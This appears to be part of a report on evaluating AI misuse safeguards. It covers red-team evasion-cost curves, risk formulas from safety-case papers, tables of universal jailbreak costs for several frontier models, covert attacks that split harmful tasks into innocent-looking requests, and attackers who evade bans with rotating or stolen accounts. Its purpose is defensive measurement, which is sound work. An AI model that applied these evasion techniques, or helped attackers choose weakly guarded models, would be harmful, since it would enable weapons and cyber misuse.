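Guru and colleagues call the owners of the 832 accounts "832 actors", but an account doesn't always correspond to one person. A person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so an investigator looking at one of them would see only part of the activity. The account behind one of the biology cases was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, and an investigator would see their activity mixed together.

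Stolen access makes the problem worse. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which let software call Claude at the customers' expense. The activist's traffic was mixed with the customers' own, so the records belonged to a legitimate business with a normal history and, quite possibly, a verified identity. This weakens both account investigation and trusted access, although an investigator may still notice that a familiar customer has started behaving strangely.

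Some attacks are also too fast for human review. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Against groups this fast, the developer needs automated layers that can interrupt an attack as it happens.

Banned attackers often come back. The operator of the hidden biology platform regained access within days and was soon using new identities. Anthropic now builds detectors for the habits of groups it has banned, which makes it harder for them to return but doesn't prevent it. A ban is therefore better seen as a delay, and its value depends on how quickly the group can return and how much it can do in the meantime.

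A ban also has no effect on what an attacker has already built. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had made its own simulation tools, which run without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished system runs on local models and remained in place.

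## Measuring the protection each attacker class meets

A developer can get a miss rate by recruiting people to play the attackers and counting how often they succeed. Records of banned accounts can't supply one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run this test and use the results to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The developer in the paper is imaginary, but several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

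### From red team to evasion curve

The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, identity checks, classifiers, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks, and daily updates that fix the jailbreaks it knows about. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. The staff who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them.

Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any wording and any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's. Plotting a red-teamer's total score against time spent gives a "safeguard evasion cost" curve. A curve that stays flat for weeks and then rises sharply suggests a universal jailbreak, which is slow to find but quick to use. A curve that climbs steadily suggests that each request needs its own jailbreak.

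AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore doesn't ban red-teamers, but tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time they would have needed to open a new one to their total. A separate red team measures that time by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

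Suppose a red-teamer spends 12 days on jailbreaks and triggers four bans, and the other team needs two days to replace each banned account. The total is then 20 days. That estimate fits a novice better than an organized group, because a group that starts with twenty accounts would lose almost no time to its first four bans. Its total would be close to 12 days.

Testing fixes requires a different adjustment. A real attacker spreads requests over a long project, so the developer's daily updates may interrupt it. A red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get every request answered in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer run an update every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. In their example, experts think a novice could use at most three answers a day. If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make variations of each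 one and give them to several red-teamers to measure more reliably how well the fixes work.

Finally, the developer combines the curves into one distribution, which shows how long evasion is likely to take for any number of requests.

### From evasion time to risk

Safeguards in this model work by delay. Some attackers give up before they succeed, and the question is how many. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a success (D), and how long attackers are willing to work (T). They also estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given time without the assistant. Tests of the model's abilities help them estimate the same chance with an unguarded assistant. The risk in each scenario is

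Risk = a × D × average of p(T)

where p(T) is the chance of success for an attacker who works for time T. The assistant's "uplift" is the risk with it minus the risk without it.

The evasion curve enters through one further equation. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes d(r) extra days, then

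p_guarded(r/Q + d(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later.

In this example, the limit of three requests a day comes from the paper, and the other numbers are invented. A project needs 90 requests, so it takes 30 days with an unguarded model. The safeguards add the 20 days calculated above. Without the assistant, the project takes 60 days. There are five attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the project has a 10% chance of success.

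| Scenario | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Guarded assistant | 50 | 10% | 0.05 |
| No assistant | 60 | 6% | 0.03 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.17 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.02, so the safeguards remove about 88% of the uplift. Most of that reduction comes from the assumption about how many people give up between day 30 and day 50, which no red team can measure.

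Clymer and colleagues use their numerical example to ask how fast a developer must react if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their simulation, risk climbs gradually, because attacks still take time, and crosses the developer's threshold after three months. The developer has promised to correct any dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so it has two months to spare.

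The margin depends on the threat. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too slow, and the paper leaves such fast attacks as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. A well-publicized jailbreak could easily attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, and the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

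### Whose protection the curves measure

The example covers one attacker class: novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks, which excludes most casual users. The calculation also excludes organized groups. The safety case addresses them with a separate claim, based on expert judgement, that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices.

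The red team is deliberately more skilled than the attackers it represents. It consists of contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards and members of the public who earn a bounty. Contractors get a bonus for success, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer, since they could then profit from finding nothing. If this team needs 20 days, a typical novice probably needs longer, so 20 days is a conservative estimate.

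For an organized group, the same curve could err in the other direction, because the group may have better people, more accounts and more time. A 20-day delay also matters little to a group that will work for a year regardless, since it still gets the same help from the model, only slightly later. The developer would need a separate red team for this class, with its own budget and requests, and separate estimates of how many such groups there are and how long they persist.

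The number of attempts is the weakest input, because it comes from a survey of experts and the red team doesn't test it. The other inputs are multiplied by it, so doubling it doubles the estimated risk. Experts can at least look at past cases of lone attackers, but past cases are a very poor guide to hostile governments, as Littlewood and Strigini warned.

Combining all attackers into one model with average values can underestimate expected damage. Suppose that in a year 99 novices each have a 1% chance of doing 1 unit of damage, and one organized group has a 50% chance of doing 100 units. The expected damage is about 51 units, nearly all of it from the group. The average attacker has a 1.49% chance of success and would do 1.99 units of damage if successful, and multiplying those averages by 100 attempts gives only about 3 units. This estimate is too low because it leaves out the covariance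 from the earlier calculation, which is large here because the attacker most likely to succeed would also do the most damage.

The formula gives the right total if it uses the average damage per *successful* attempt, but experts could estimate that average only if they already knew which class succeeds. Running the model once for each class and adding up the results is simpler and safer.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

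Researchers can also estimate the cost of evasion in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for finding a universal jailbreak for the leading models of four companies. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and tested 1,500 combinations. Software chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

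The test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on at least 75% of those 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

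The table gives the estimated cost for an attacker who tries combinations at random, screens each one cheaply, and thoroughly tests only the promising ones.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
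| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means the search found no universal jailbreak. If one exists among combinations of this kind, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much. Claude and GPT have the same figure because it reflects how far they searched, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally hard to jailbreak.

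Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 231 and 18. Efficient searching also mattered, since an attacker who skipped the cheap screening and fully tested every combination would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

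These are costs for one attacker, who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues say that for any other attacker, the figures can be used to compare models but not to price an attack, and they leave estimates for different kinds of attacker to future work. The costs cover only use of the models, so they exclude the time and money an attacker would spend replacing banned accounts.

The test also left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses, as a persistent jailbreaker would. The clean results for Claude and GPT are therefore good evidence about people who recombine published tricks, but much weaker evidence about jailbreakers who develop their own. The automated graders probably also undercounted successes, since they missed about 24% of those that human reviewers identified.

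A single score per model would hide differences between domains. Grok 4.5 resisted every attack in the biological domain, including the kind that had produced ten universal jailbreaks against its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, it was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

FAR.AI's minimal standard is deliberately low. A developer should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered example of these common jailbreaks reliably produces help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but a developer that fails it has not adopted defences its competitors already use.

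The gap between companies matters because attackers can choose which model to attack. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon can ignore the two models that cost over $14,200 to jailbreak and pay about $102 to jailbreak the cheapest. Better safeguards on Claude wouldn't change that price. They would still deny the attacker whatever Claude can do that the other model can't, but FAR.AI didn't test whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or how much they would help.

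Attackers who try several assistants also complicate the uplift model. If the scenario without the assistant includes other developers' assistants, one badly guarded competitor raises the existing risk and makes every other model's uplift look smaller. Each developer could then show that its own model adds little risk, even though attackers still had an easy source of help.

### Checks across a user's history

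FAR.AI tested requests that were each harmful on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who split a harmful task into separate requests that look innocent, as organized groups are expected to do.

The test required questions for which a powerful model would make a real difference. The 4,800 candidates were filtered to those that strong models could answer, a safety-trained model refused, and weak, freely available models usually got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The questions were multiple-choice, so an attacker could get some right by guessing.

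When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and the best covert attack raised it to 50.6%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less often, conventional jailbreaks did slightly better than covert attacks. So covert attacks had the greatest advantage over jailbreaks where the ordinary safeguards were strongest. These are older models, but a developer that strengthens its defences against jailbreakers should still expect more attackers to use covert attacks.

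Brown and colleagues then compared checks on single requests with checks on a user's history. They scored each check by how often it ranked a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard classifier scored 0.60 on covert requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

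The history check kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. With the trained classifier as judge, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, which halves the proportion of pairs that the check ranks wrongly. History therefore reveals misuse that single requests hide, provided that the model judging it is good enough to connect the requests. Even on individual prompts, the trained classifier did much better than guessing, so the paper's reference to the "impossibility" of detecting misuse from them is too strong.

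The two layers also share a weakness. The single-request classifier keeps only the requests it scores as suspicious enough, so important ones it scores as harmless may never reach the model that reads the history. Attackers who adapted to the history check could still cause many more false alarms among innocent users.

The results also assume that the developer can trace all of a user's requests to one person, so they probably overstate the protection against a group with twenty accounts.

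### Switching the layers off

None of these methods directly shows whether assigning layers to attacker classes leaves each class facing only one layer. A developer could find out by switching off one layer at a time and measuring how often each class succeeds. The table shows possible results for casual users, using the invented 5% miss rate from earlier for every layer that works against them.

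| Stack | All layers on | Refusals off | Classifier off | Investigators off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer per class | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Nested, layers miss independently | 0.0125% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Nested, layers miss the same attempts | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With every layer on, a stack that assigns one layer to each attacker class gives the same test results as a nested stack whose layers all share the same flaw. Switching off the refusals lets every casual user through the first stack but changes nothing in the second, because its remaining layers stop everyone the refusals had stopped.

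To fill in a coverage table, the developer also has to test each layer alone. Three layers can be on or off in eight combinations, so testing every combination against three attacker classes takes 24 experiments. The developer could run these on a private copy of its system with less dangerous substitute requests, as Clymer and colleagues suggest for requests too hazardous to give to a red team.

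The experiments would have to let red-teamers change their approach each time, since an attacker who knows that nobody is investigating can be much less careful. The investigators should work as they normally do, without knowing which accounts belong to the test. If they open cases only when the classifier flags something, they will open none while it is switched off, and the results should show that effect.

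Low success rates take many attempts to measure. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than the 0.0125% in the table would therefore take about 24,000 attempts, all of them failures. Software can replay that many copied jailbreaks to represent casual users. But a realistic campaign by an organized group takes skilled people weeks, and even if ten campaigns all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

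For that class, it would make more sense to fill the cells with the time or money evasion takes. Even a few campaigns could show whether switching off a layer saves the group two days or two months.

AISI's voluntary guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), would allow a test like this but doesn't call for one. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers they have in mind, and list the safeguards they plan to use. They should then gather evidence that the safeguards work, involve outside testers or reviewers, and repeat the assessment regularly. Red teams can test the safeguards together or individually. A developer could therefore follow all of this advice while testing only all the safeguards together, against one kind of attacker.

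Developers have published parts of a coverage table. OpenAI measured how often Astra refused cyber jailbreaks with the other safeguards off, and how much more its models would do for trusted users once it removed the system-level guardrails. Anthropic reported how many attacks its classifiers blocked. These results show the effect of individual layers, but they don't compare how well the same stack protects against a casual user, a persistent jailbreaker and an organized group.

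According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, current evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and don't cover the whole stack, which also includes access controls and monitoring after release. The report recommends publishing results for each major version of a service, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. It also sketches a preliminary framework of "safeguard levels" that would rate a whole stack against different kinds of attacker.
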